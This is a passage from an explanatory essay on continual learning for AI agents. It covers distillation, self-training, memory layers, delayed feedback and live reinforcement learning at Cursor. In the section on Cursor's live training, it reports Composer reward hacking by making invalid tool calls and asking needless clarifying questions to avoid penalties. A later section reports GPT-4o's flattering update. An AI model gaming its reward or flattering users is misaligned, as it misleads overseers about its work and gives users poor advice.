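If earlier training has pushed $w$ and $b$ so far that $w \cdot x + b$ is negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. A small change to its weights then does not change the error, so ordinary training never adjusts them again. A network with many such units has fewer that can still learn. Lampinen notes that two routine techniques reduce the problem: layer normalisation, which keeps the activity of units within a steady range, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Some researchers think that experiments exaggerate the problem by switching abruptly between tasks.

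Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is even more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about their new company, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop. This algorithm regularly replaces a few little-used units with fresh ones. That directly addresses loss of plasticity, but it is less clear how fresh units would protect the knowledge stored in the old ones.

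### Distilling a context into the model

A model with good notes in its context window already behaves as the developer wants. Context distillation trains a copy of the model to behave the same way without the notes. Let $c$ be the notes, $x$ the text of a task so far, $p$ the original model's probabilities for the next token, and $\phi$ the numbers that training may change. The aim is to minimise

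$$\sum_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid c, x)\,\|\,p_\phi(\cdot \mid x)\bigr), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

The second expression is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. Suppose someone asks for the packaging supplier's terms. With the notes, the model gives "30" a probability of 90% and "45" a probability of 10%. Without the notes, it gives them 20% and 80%, and the divergence is about 1.15. If training changes the probabilities without the notes to 80% and 20%, the divergence falls to about 0.04.

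Training the model directly on the text of the notes works badly. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Cartridges* with long documents such as company reports. The model memorised a document almost perfectly but did poorly on any question that required more than reciting it.

Eyuboglu and colleagues then generated conversations about the document between two copies of the model. One copy writes a question or request, and the other writes a reply with part of the document in view. The researchers then used context distillation to train on these conversations. The opening prompts vary, including requests for summaries, practical uses and creative writing. This variety raised accuracy on a set of medical records from 43.6% to 48.4%.

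The method trains a small replacement for the key-value cache without changing the model's weights. The cache is the record a model builds as it reads so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text for each new word. Eyuboglu and colleagues call the trained cache a Cartridge. On average, Cartridges matched the quality of answers from the full text while using 38.6 times less memory. One held a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers, although the model could read only 128,000 tokens at a time.

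Freezing the weights also protected what the model already knew. When Eyuboglu and colleagues used LoRA instead and increased its size, accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. With the trained cache, it fell only to 54.3%. But the harness still has to choose and load the right Cartridge, so a Cartridge is closer to a condensed file than to an accountant's habit.

### Self-distillation fine-tuning

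*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which puts new material into a model's weights by using the same model as both student and teacher.

1. The student receives a task $x$ and writes its own answer.
2. The teacher is the same model with an expert's demonstration $c$ in its context window. At each point in the student's answer, it gives its own probabilities for the next token.
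3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, and the process repeats with another task.

The basic objective, where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi$ the teacher, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\bigr).$$

In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with the two sides swapped. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) points out that distillation usually needs a teacher stronger than the student. Here the demonstration makes the teacher stronger. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of the tasks without a demonstration and all of them with one.

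The important difference from ordinary fine-tuning is that the model trains on answers it wrote itself. An expert's answers may be worded in ways the model would never choose, and imitating them can move it far from its old behaviour. *RL's Razor* found that this distance largely determines how much a model forgets. Reinforcement learning, which also uses the model's own attempts, caused less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning even when both reached the same accuracy on the new task. In the tool test, the model trained with ordinary fine-tuning had a KL divergence of 1.26 from the original, compared with 0.68 for the SDFT teacher.

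Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether a model could learn new knowledge from articles about natural disasters in 2025, which it could not have seen in its earlier training. Some questions were about one event, while others were indirect, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% |
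| Predicting the articles' text | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in context | 91% | 100% |

The indirect questions come closest in these experiments to testing consolidation, because a good answer may draw on several articles that the model can no longer see. They are still easier than the invoice agent's problem. Each article describes its own disaster, so the model has to store the facts and combine them when someone asks. The invoice agent has to notice that split deliveries matter without being asked about them.

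A model trained with SDFT also learned three skills in a row, in chemistry, tool use and medicine, and kept the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill faded once training on the next began. Shenfeld and colleagues report that models trained with SDFT still lose some older abilities, and that the training takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Some models also picked up odd habits, such as beginning answers with phrases like "Based on the text" when there was no text in view.

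The method depends on how well a model learns from its context. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a 3-billion-weight model, but four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion, so much larger models might benefit more. Its need for expert demonstrations is harder to meet, because an agent at work rarely gets them. In a related method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, the teacher receives feedback such as error messages instead of correct answers. That would suit the invoice agent better, since failed reconciliations produce many error messages.

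### A model that writes its own training material

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write notes on a text before learning it, as a student might when revising for an exam. Their system, SEAL, has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, and a program fine-tunes the model on the passage and the list. In the outer loop, the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and reinforcement learning encourages the kind of list that led to the best answers.

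How much the model learned depended heavily on the text it trained on. It answered 32.7% of the questions correctly with no training on the passages, and only 33.5% after training on a passage alone. Accuracy rose to 39.7% when the training text also included implications that the model wrote before any reinforcement learning, and to 46.3% when the much larger GPT-4.1 wrote them. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, accuracy reached 47.0% with implications the model wrote itself.

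Of these methods, SEAL comes closest to combining extraction with storage, since it learns to restate material in a form worth keeping. However, it draws each list of restatements from a single passage, and its training requires questions with known answers. Testing one list also takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the model must be fine-tuned each time.

SEAL did not prevent forgetting either. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another, its scores on earlier passages gradually fell. The model did not collapse, but an agent that updated itself every night would make hundreds of such updates a year.

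### Changing only a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues tried to reduce forgetting by changing far fewer weights. They replaced one layer in the middle of a model with a memory layer, a table of about a million slots. For each token, the model looks up a small number of relevant slots. The slots are trainable weights, so the harness doesn't need to search for a fact stored there.

Training every slot that the model reads still caused forgetting, because some slots help with grammar or other general work. Lin and colleagues therefore scored each slot $i$ with a formula from document search:

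$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B| + 1}{n_i + 1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the model reads the slot while processing the new material, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of general text, and $n_i$ is the number of those batches in which the model uses the slot. If the sample has 1,000 batches, a slot that accounts for 5% of the reads on the new material but is used in every batch scores zero. A slot that accounts for 2% of the reads but is used in only nine batches scores about 0.09. Training changes the highest-scoring slots and leaves the rest of the model fixed.

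The main test taught a model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, then measured its score on a different set of general-knowledge questions.

| What training could change | Fall in score on the other questions |
|---|---|
| All the weights | 89% |
| A small added set of weights (LoRA) | 71% |
| 500 memory slots at each step | 11% |

The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts. Part of its advantage came from a simpler rule for updating weights, but it still forgot less when all three methods used the same rule. With the simpler rule, the other two methods forgot less than before but also learned less.

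*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that have already been pretrained. Few developers would retrain a model from scratch to get these layers. It too reports that the models learned quickly and forgot very little, whereas training all the weights badly damaged their reasoning.

Lin and colleagues tested a model with only 1.3 billion weights, and it had to learn only facts, which a database can also store. They acknowledge these limits and hope the method will let agents get better at coding by learning from their mistakes. Facts are probably the easiest thing to store in a few slots. A skill, such as a better way of reconciling accounts, might affect how the model reads, compares and checks, and so require changes in many more places.

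### Learning while reading

The methods so far treat training as a separate event. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model that trains itself as it reads. It can look back directly over only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it adjusts some of its weights to predict that stretch of text better:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_i(W_{i-1})$$

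Here $\ell_i$ is the average prediction error on the $i$th stretch, $\nabla \ell_i$ is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the step size. A text of 128,000 tokens leads to about 128 small updates.

An ordinary model gains little from this because it wasn't trained to learn in such small steps. Tandon and colleagues therefore ran the whole procedure on many texts during development and chose starting weights $W_0$ that led to good predictions after the updates. They also changed only the last quarter of the model's layers and gave those layers an extra part that stays fixed, to protect older knowledge.

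At 128,000 tokens, a model of 3 billion weights that could look back over only a short stretch of text, but updated its weights as it read, predicted text slightly better than a model that could look back over everything. It also processed the text 2.7 times faster. Its lead was already present in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update, so the lead came from the starting weights. The updates helped it keep pace later in the text, where a model with the same short view and no updates fell behind.

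The self-training model did not retain exact details. When Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in a text of 128,000 tokens, the full-memory model found it 99% of the time and the self-training model 6%. A model that could see the same short stretch of text at once but made no updates found it 7% of the time, so the updates did not improve this kind of recall. This is like remembering the gist of a lecture but not its first word, and it is a good reason to keep a searchable record as well. The learning is also temporary, since the model starts each new text from $W_0$. To consolidate experience, the system would have to carry something useful from one text to the next.

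In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) criticize ordinary language models for having only two speeds of learning. The attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones, responds to every new token, while the layers that hold general knowledge never change after release. The paper's design, Hope, chains several blocks that update at different intervals. One block might change every thousand tokens, the next every ten thousand and another every hundred thousand. If new text overwrites something in a fast block, a slower one may still hold it, and the design lets that knowledge return to the fast block.

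Behrouz and colleagues converted existing Llama models to this design and trained them further. They then had the models sort text into categories that arrived in groups over time, such as 77 kinds of questions that customers ask a bank. Hope beat every other method in the comparison, including an equally trained model that kept the examples in its context. It did worse than an ordinary model in some searches for exact details. For example, it found a hidden number in a 16,000-token text 78.2% of the time, compared with 94.2% for the ordinary model.

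Sorting bank queries is a fairly narrow test of learning. Behrouz and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison with the brain is incomplete. They modelled the rapid strengthening of memories just after an experience but left out the later stage, in which the brain replays them. According to complementary learning systems theory, this later stage is what builds general knowledge.

### Has scale made forgetting a minor problem?

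Lampinen thinks researchers spent years on the wrong problem by focusing on forgetting. A modern language model goes through pretraining, fine-tuning and several kinds of reinforcement learning on very different material, and it would be useless if each stage erased what it had learned in the last. Lampinen credits the models' size and the breadth of their pretraining for preserving earlier learning. Both reduce forgetting, and the effect is stronger when they are combined.

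The payment-terms network helps explain why a network's size affects interference. Learning about one supplier disturbed what the network had learned about another in proportion to $x \cdot x'$, the overlap between them. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 10% for 100 dimensions and 1% for 10,000. Real tasks are not random directions, but Lampinen cites evidence that updates for different tasks interfere less in wider networks.

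Lampinen considers transfer the harder problem. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, and the new concept may also improve their grasp of the old ones. Language models have trained on far more tasks than any person, but they do not learn a new field as efficiently as that experience would suggest. They can often learn a task within one context, but there is no general method for making that learning useful elsewhere. The invoice agent would need to remember what it learned about split deliveries without damaging its other knowledge, and that lesson should also help it understand a dispute over a partial refund more quickly.

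Lampinen's argument from training pipelines is strong evidence that training a model in a few large, well-planned stages need not cause catastrophic forgetting. It is weaker evidence about thousands of small updates on whatever an agent happened to do that day, because developers choose the order of the large stages, mix in older material and test the result before release.

People who train models are less sure that the old problem is over. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three of them what technical obstacle could most plausibly keep superintelligence from transforming the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, Zyphra's chief technology officer, described a future in which AI excels at everything that can be benchmarked but generalises poorly to real situations, and continual learning remains unsolved. Millidge considered this unlikely.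 John Schulman, Thinking Machines' chief scientist, agreed with the scenario and added that models might stay limited by poor judgement and an inability to check their own work.

The third, Charlie O'Neill, heads model training at Baseten, which runs and trains models for other firms. O'Neill reportedly said that hundreds of small supervised updates still cause forgetting, while reinforcement learning preserves old abilities but adds little knowledge. Experiments on smaller models had similar results. SEAL gradually lost earlier lessons as it learned new ones, and *RL's Razor* found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training. Reinforcement learning would also be a poor way to teach facts, because a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, and a model can learn the packaging supplier's terms from it only by guessing them first.

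SDFT partly answers O'Neill, since it added new facts while training on the model's own answers. But its longest test had three skills in a row, not hundreds of updates. Lampinen could fairly reply that these experiments used models with between 1.3 and 14 billion weights, and that larger models should forget less. A test that gave a leading model several hundred small updates, and measured both its old abilities and how quickly it learned the last few updates, would do much to settle the question.

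Baseten argues that the answer depends on how much knowledge a model needs. Baseten (2026) calls continual learning "essentially solved" for narrow tasks such as extracting data from documents, because a firm can collect examples and keep fine-tuning. In another essay, it says that a model that handles only insurance claims can change freely, while a general model has far more existing knowledge to protect. Baseten sells this kind of specialisation, so it has a reason to stress the point, but its argument is compatible with Lampinen's. A larger network has more room for new lessons, but if it is also more general, those lessons might damage more of what it has already learned.

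### What released models still do not do

As of early December 2026, no developer has announced a general-purpose model that turns each user's experience into lasting changes to its own weights while it is in service. ChatGPT's dreaming changes only text, not the model's weights, and a person still has to start fine-tuning. Cursor updates its coding model from live use, but that model is specialized, and the company runs the training.

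Lampinen suspects that expense and technical difficulty are holding developers back more than any flaw in the methods. Training one Cartridge took Eyuboglu and colleagues about half an hour on eight high-end chips, for a model of only 8 billion weights. Doing this daily for a million users would keep roughly 167,000 chips running around the clock. The researchers had not optimised the process, and it could run at night on idle machines, so the cost should fall. But a developer would still have to test a million slightly different models.

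For now, the invoice agent would do best with a monthly offline pass that looks for patterns in the original dispute records. If the pass found the split-delivery pattern, it could add a rule to the agent's skill file. As long as the harness loaded that file, the agent could then warn about a split delivery from a new supplier, even if the old records were gone.

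## Can a system learn from rare, late or unclear feedback?

A monthly pass through old records might easily miss the repairs that the invoice agent entered as equipment. Nothing in January's records marks those entries as mistakes, and the accounts balance either way, so the first sign of trouble is the audit in June.

### One score for thousands of actions

The standard approach to credit assignment in reinforcement learning is to encourage or discourage every action according to the final result, and to rely on many attempts to average out the errors. The basic policy-gradient method changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

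$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[(R - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Bigr].$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $s_t$ is the model's input at that step, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the model gives to that action. Each term in the sum is the change in the weights that would make one action more likely. $R$ is the final reward, and $b$ is a baseline, often the average reward for similar attempts.

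The factor $(R - b)$ is the same at every step. Suppose half of the agent's reconciliations succeed, and a success earns 1 while a failure earns 0. Then $b$ is 0.5. After a success, training encourages all thousand actions equally, including a pointless search through the wrong folder. After a failure, it discourages all thousand, even if 999 of them were right. The method still works because good actions turn up slightly more often in successful attempts.

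That difference gets harder to see as tasks get longer. If a result depends equally on $N$ independent choices, the correlation between any one choice and the result is $1/\sqrt{N}$. For 1,000 choices this is about 3%, and detecting it takes roughly 8,000 attempts. Real training needs fewer, because it can use weak evidence and similar choices share weights. But a coding agent's attempt can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, and one bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. TechTalks' *How Cursor's Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) adds that a reward of zero may lead a model to change behaviour that was fine.

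A model learns nothing from a reward that never varies. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model attempts the same task several times and the group's average reward serves as $b$. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) points out that if every attempt fails, $R - b$ is zero for all of them and learning stalls.

### How many results would it take?

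Even with only one choice to judge, chance can hide its effect. Suppose one way of handling disputes succeeds 50% of the time and another 55%. By the usual statistical standards, a test should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting this one. The number of trials needed for each method is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.50\times0.50+0.55\times0.45)}{(0.55-0.50)^2} \approx 1{,}600.$$

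A worker who got one result a month would need about 260 years to test both methods. A firm running 3,200 copies of an agent, half using each method, could have the answer in a month. AI systems have this advantage over people only if someone assigns the methods at random and collects the results. The results must also be fairly independent, since a recession could change the outcome of every dispute at once.

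Running more copies of a system doesn't shorten a delay. A result that takes five months to arrive with one copy still takes five months with 3,200. Extra copies also can't help much with a decision that only one firm ever faces.

### Learning from one result

People rarely learn by counting thousands of outcomes. An accountant who reviews the books after an audit, for example, has only a few explanations to check. Perhaps someone entered the wrong price, failed to lower the book value of old machines, or recorded repairs as purchases.

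Advice makes this easier. The auditor can explain that fixing a machine is normally an expense, so the accountant doesn't have to discover the rule through more bad audits. Careful workers also ask for feedback early, for example by asking a colleague to check their first few entries of an unfamiliar kind.

Causal reasoning works well here because accounting has clear rules and leaves a written trail. It is less reliable for Patel's video editor. If an episode loses viewers, the editor can easily blame a slow opening when the cause was a football match that evening. Someone who reasons confidently from one result can learn the wrong lesson much faster than someone who waits for more results.

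An AI agent can use similar methods without changing its weights. A current model knows a good deal of accounting, so with the finding and January's log it could probably trace the error and write a correct rule in its skill file. It can also check its own work as it goes, but each check catches only certain kinds of mistakes. Adding up the totals again, for example, would not show that a repair had been recorded in the wrong account. Reflection has the same weakness, and the agent that labelled financial terms got worse when it had only its own judgement to learn from.

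### Turning a comment into many small corrections

Written feedback can also improve the training of a model's weights. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), introduced by Hübotter and colleagues, works like SDFT, except that the teacher sees a comment such as "This repair should not count as equipment" instead of an expert's demonstration.

The model answers a task $x$, then rereads its answer $y$ with the feedback $f$ in view. For each possible token $v$ at position $t$, the signal is

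$$A_t(v) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the invoice agent gave "equipment" a probability of 70% and "repairs" 25%. After it reads the comment, these become 5% and 90%. The signal is about −2.6 for "equipment" and +1.3 for "repairs", and close to zero for the invoice number, which the comment doesn't affect. In a real example from the paper, a model wrote a program to list the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The model lowered its probability for the small piece of code that added the last number and left most of the rest unchanged.

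Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 recent programming problems with a model of 8 billion weights. The model solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after training with GRPO and 48.8% after training with SDPO. SDPO needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final score. When they averaged SDPO's signals into one number for each answer, it still beat GRPO, but by less. So the model gained both from the extra information in the feedback and from having it applied to specific parts of each answer.

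SDPO can also learn before its first success, because error messages provide information even when an attempt fails. On problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 tries, SDPO found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. Where only pass-or-fail scores were available, it used one of the model's own successful answers as feedback on the failures, and averaged 70.2% across science and tool-use tasks, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

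SDPO depends on the model recognising its mistake when given a clue. It did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion weights, but improved relative to GRPO as model size increased. Training can also become unstable because the model is teaching itself. Without a safeguard to slow changes in the teacher, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down.

Cursor used a similar technique to train Composer 2.5, the version of its coding model released in May 2026. If the model tried to call a tool that didn't exist, the training program inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and adjusted the weights for that turn only. Cursor also used such hints for coding style and communication. The announcement doesn't compare results with and without the hints, so it is hard to say how much they contributed.

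None of this removes the delay in the invoice example. In SDPO's tests, the feedback arrived right after the attempt. To use June's finding the same way, the firm would need a saved record of what the agent saw in January, and the agent would still have to work out which entries the finding was about.

### Agents that train on their users' replies

A working agent gets a reply to nearly everything it does, even if nobody rates its actions. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses those replies to train OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent.

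1. The user's next message, or the output of a tool, shows how the last action went. If the user asks the same question again, for example, the first answer was probably poor.
2. A judge model votes several times on whether the action was good, bad or unclear, and the majority vote becomes a score.
3. If the reply contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge condenses it into a hint.
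4. The agent's model rereads its action with the hint in view, as in SDPO, and training moves its ordinary behaviour in that direction. The score adjusts the weights too.

Training runs in the background after every 16 samples, so the user doesn't have to wait. A bad hint can change the model a lot, so the system chooses hints that agree fairly well with what the model was already likely to write, and it limits the size of each correction.

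Wang and colleagues tested this on three simulated users who gave the agent school mathematics tasks. A student wanted homework that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted warm comments. The table shows the average number of sessions the agent needed before its first reply suited the user three times in a row.

| Method | Three users sharing one model | A separate model for each user |
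|---|---|---|
| Training on scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Training on scores | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Training on hints | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0's memory, without training | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Learning from hints alone was slow, probably because few replies contain a usable correction. With a separate model for each user, the full method was no faster than saving notes in Mem0, although notes take up space in the context window every time. The simulated users' wishes were also very easy to detect. The grader, for instance, wanted at least 100 tokens. The result is good evidence that ordinary replies can train a model, but it provides little evidence about feedback that arrives late or that real people express badly.

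*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines training with skill files. After failures, a language model writes new instructions that the agent can use at once. The system updates the weights later, while the user is asleep, in a meeting or away from the keyboard. It discards records from before the latest instructions, because training on them could penalise the weights for a mistake that a new skill file had already fixed, which would be a credit-assignment error.

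Over 30 simulated workdays, the Kimi-K2.5 model answered 21.4% of questions correctly without learning, 28.3% with new skills and 40.6% with skills and training. On file-editing tasks, where every detail had to be right, it completed 2.0% with or without skills, but 16.5% after training. In one case the skill file specified how to format a date, but the agent still left out a required field until training corrected the habit. Xia and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves and gave the agent the result of each round before the next one, so it received plenty of feedback with hardly any delay.

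### Cursor's training on live use

Cursor has gone further than these experiments by training on millions of real interactions. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and zero if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

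$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

Tab therefore does best by making no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. Because Cursor received over 400 million requests a day, it could release a version, collect reactions and be ready for the next training step within two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, but users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed.

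Composer does longer jobs, so its feedback is less direct. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of usage data, turns users' responses into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then runs tests on the new version, including CursorBench, which Epoch AI describes as a set of ambiguous coding tasks from real sessions. Cursor releases the new version only if the tests show no significant decline.

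In a comparison on live users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest and measured by Cursor itself, but they are among the few published results from training a released model on live use. No single programmer would notice a 2% improvement, so detecting one requires pooling data from many users. Pooling also means that Composer learns what suits its users in general rather than one firm's conventions, though Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations.

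Composer also found ways to get better rewards without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it could lose no reward for code it hadn't written. Asking questions can be sensible, but the number of edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

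Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating easier to catch, because real users complain when the work doesn't get done. This is plausible for broken code. Catching cheating also requires someone to be watching, and in the second case Cursor noticed the problem through its monitoring.

Cursor may no longer use the five-hour cycle. Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company in August 2026. The model menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, later listed Grok but not Composer.

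### When users reward flattery

People do not always complain when a model gets worse. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more flattering and encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes its model's increased flattery to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

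For example, suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If training uses only the main reward, it favours the honest answer. If ratings make up 40% of the combined score, the honest answer gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery even though the main reward still counts for more.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automatic test results looked good, and the users who tried the model early seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and decided to trust the users. It later called this the wrong decision. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go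 wrong.

OpenAI trained and released GPT-4o as an ordinary update, whereas Composer learned live. GPT-4o's failure is still relevant to live training because its training and final check both relied on the same kind of misleading signal. A programmer can often see within minutes that an edit is broken, but someone who asks whether to leave a job may not know for years whether the advice was good, and until then can only rate how the answer felt. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. First impressions of whole models can also be misleading. In the discussion that Patel hosted, John Schulman said that new models repeatedly amaze people, then start to seem dumb after a month or so.

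### An accepted edit and code that lasts

A company that trains on fast feedback is using a proxy, a measurement that stands in for what it wants. For a coding agent, the fastest proxy is whether the user accepts an edit. A slower but better one is whether the edit is still there later. The customer wants code that still works a year from now and that other people can maintain.

Users' acceptance of code edits may be getting less informative as feedback. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the share of Cursor users who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. Someone who accepts an edit without reading it provides little evidence about its quality. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a study in which project maintainers accepted 83.8% of 567 changes by Claude Code, but notes that this doesn't show whether the projects'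 quality held up over the following months.

Cursor uses a slower measure to compare versions of its agent harness. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, call it the "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's code that remains after fixed intervals. Cursor also has a language model read users' replies, treating a move to the next feature as a good sign and a pasted error report as a bad one. For Composer's training, however, feedback typically arrived within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because users will judge finished work instead of single edits.

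Researchers can follow code for much longer, but the results are hard to interpret. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that, at any given time, agent-written code in open-source projects was 16% less likely to be changed than human code. *Agent-Generated Code Churns Faster* (Vaughan, 2026) reports a study of 110,000 proposed changes that found the opposite. About half of the lines people added were still unchanged after three days, compared with a clearly smaller share of agents' lines. One possible reason is that agents worked on different projects. About 75% of the changes by OpenAI's Codex went to projects with no public following, compared with 40.5% of those by people, and new personal projects probably change quickly whoever writes the code. Long survival can also be misleading, since bad code may last for years because nobody uses it or dares to change it.

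Training on slow results is also difficult because the model keeps changing. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release about 1,750 versions in a year, so a result that took a year to arrive would concern a much older version. Policy-gradient training works best on the current model's own actions. A developer could instead use old cases to train a second model to predict the late result from early signs, then reward the agent according to the prediction. Such predictions are still weak for code. Given one piece of code that later changed and one that did not, the method in *Will It Survive?* could identify the one that changed about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

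Banks use delayed feedback when they update credit-scoring models with data on which borrowers repaid. Each loan has one main decision and a recorded outcome, so the bank doesn't have to work out which of many decisions led to the result. An agent working for a year makes many thousands of connected decisions, and other people also affect the results. No developer has publicly described a deployed language model that updates its weights using results that arrive months later.

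Notes have an advantage here, because a rule in a skill file can outlast the version of the model that made the mistake. The firm could also get better feedback sooner. If one in ten new entries in the equipment account were actually a repair, an accountant who checked twenty entries at random would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one mistake. If the firm had done this at the end of January, the agent could have corrected its method five months before the audit.

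## Can a system keep up with changing preferences?

What the finance manager wants from the weekly report may change between January and June, while the rule an accountant uses to check the equipment entries will still be the same.

### Why a preference is not just another fact

A supplier's payment terms are the same whoever asks, and the supplier normally announces a change. But a preference may go unstated, and it can differ between readers of the same report, such as the manager and the auditor. It may also depend on the situation. A manager who likes one page in an ordinary week may want every detail before a meeting with the bank. An agent should also refuse some wishes, such as a request to leave an overdue debt out of the auditor's copy.

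Preferences also change without notice. To measure how often, *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named events they had planned and rated six preferences that each event might affect, beforehand and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. An assistant would miss many of these shifts if it never expected them, but it would usually be wrong if it assumed one after every event.

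### How assistants learn what someone wants

In the simplest method, the user gives an instruction and the harness copies it into the context window. This works well when users know what they want and bother to write it down.

Assistants also infer a profile from past chats. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites leaked system prompts suggesting that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually load a fixed set of memories about the user at the start of each conversation. The model then sees those memories whether or not they are relevant to the topic.

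Inferring preferences from behaviour takes a lot of evidence. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) built user profiles from social media activity, only about 5% of which was explicit, such as a like or a comment. It counted a preference as lasting if it was supported by at least 20 explicit actions or 100 implicit ones, such as watching a video to the end. An agent that writes one report a week and gets one implicit signal from each would take about two years to collect 100, so it has to depend more on what the manager says.

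A third method trains the model's weights on one user's choices or edits. In the OpenClaw-RL experiment, this was no faster than saving notes. The model also needs more training if the user's preferences change, whereas anyone can edit a note in seconds.

Developers can instead train the general skill of following preferences. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on examples of answers that respected a user's stated wishes. The model got better at following preferences on topics its training didn't cover. This kind of training doesn't go out of date when one person changes their mind.

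### A new rule or an exception?

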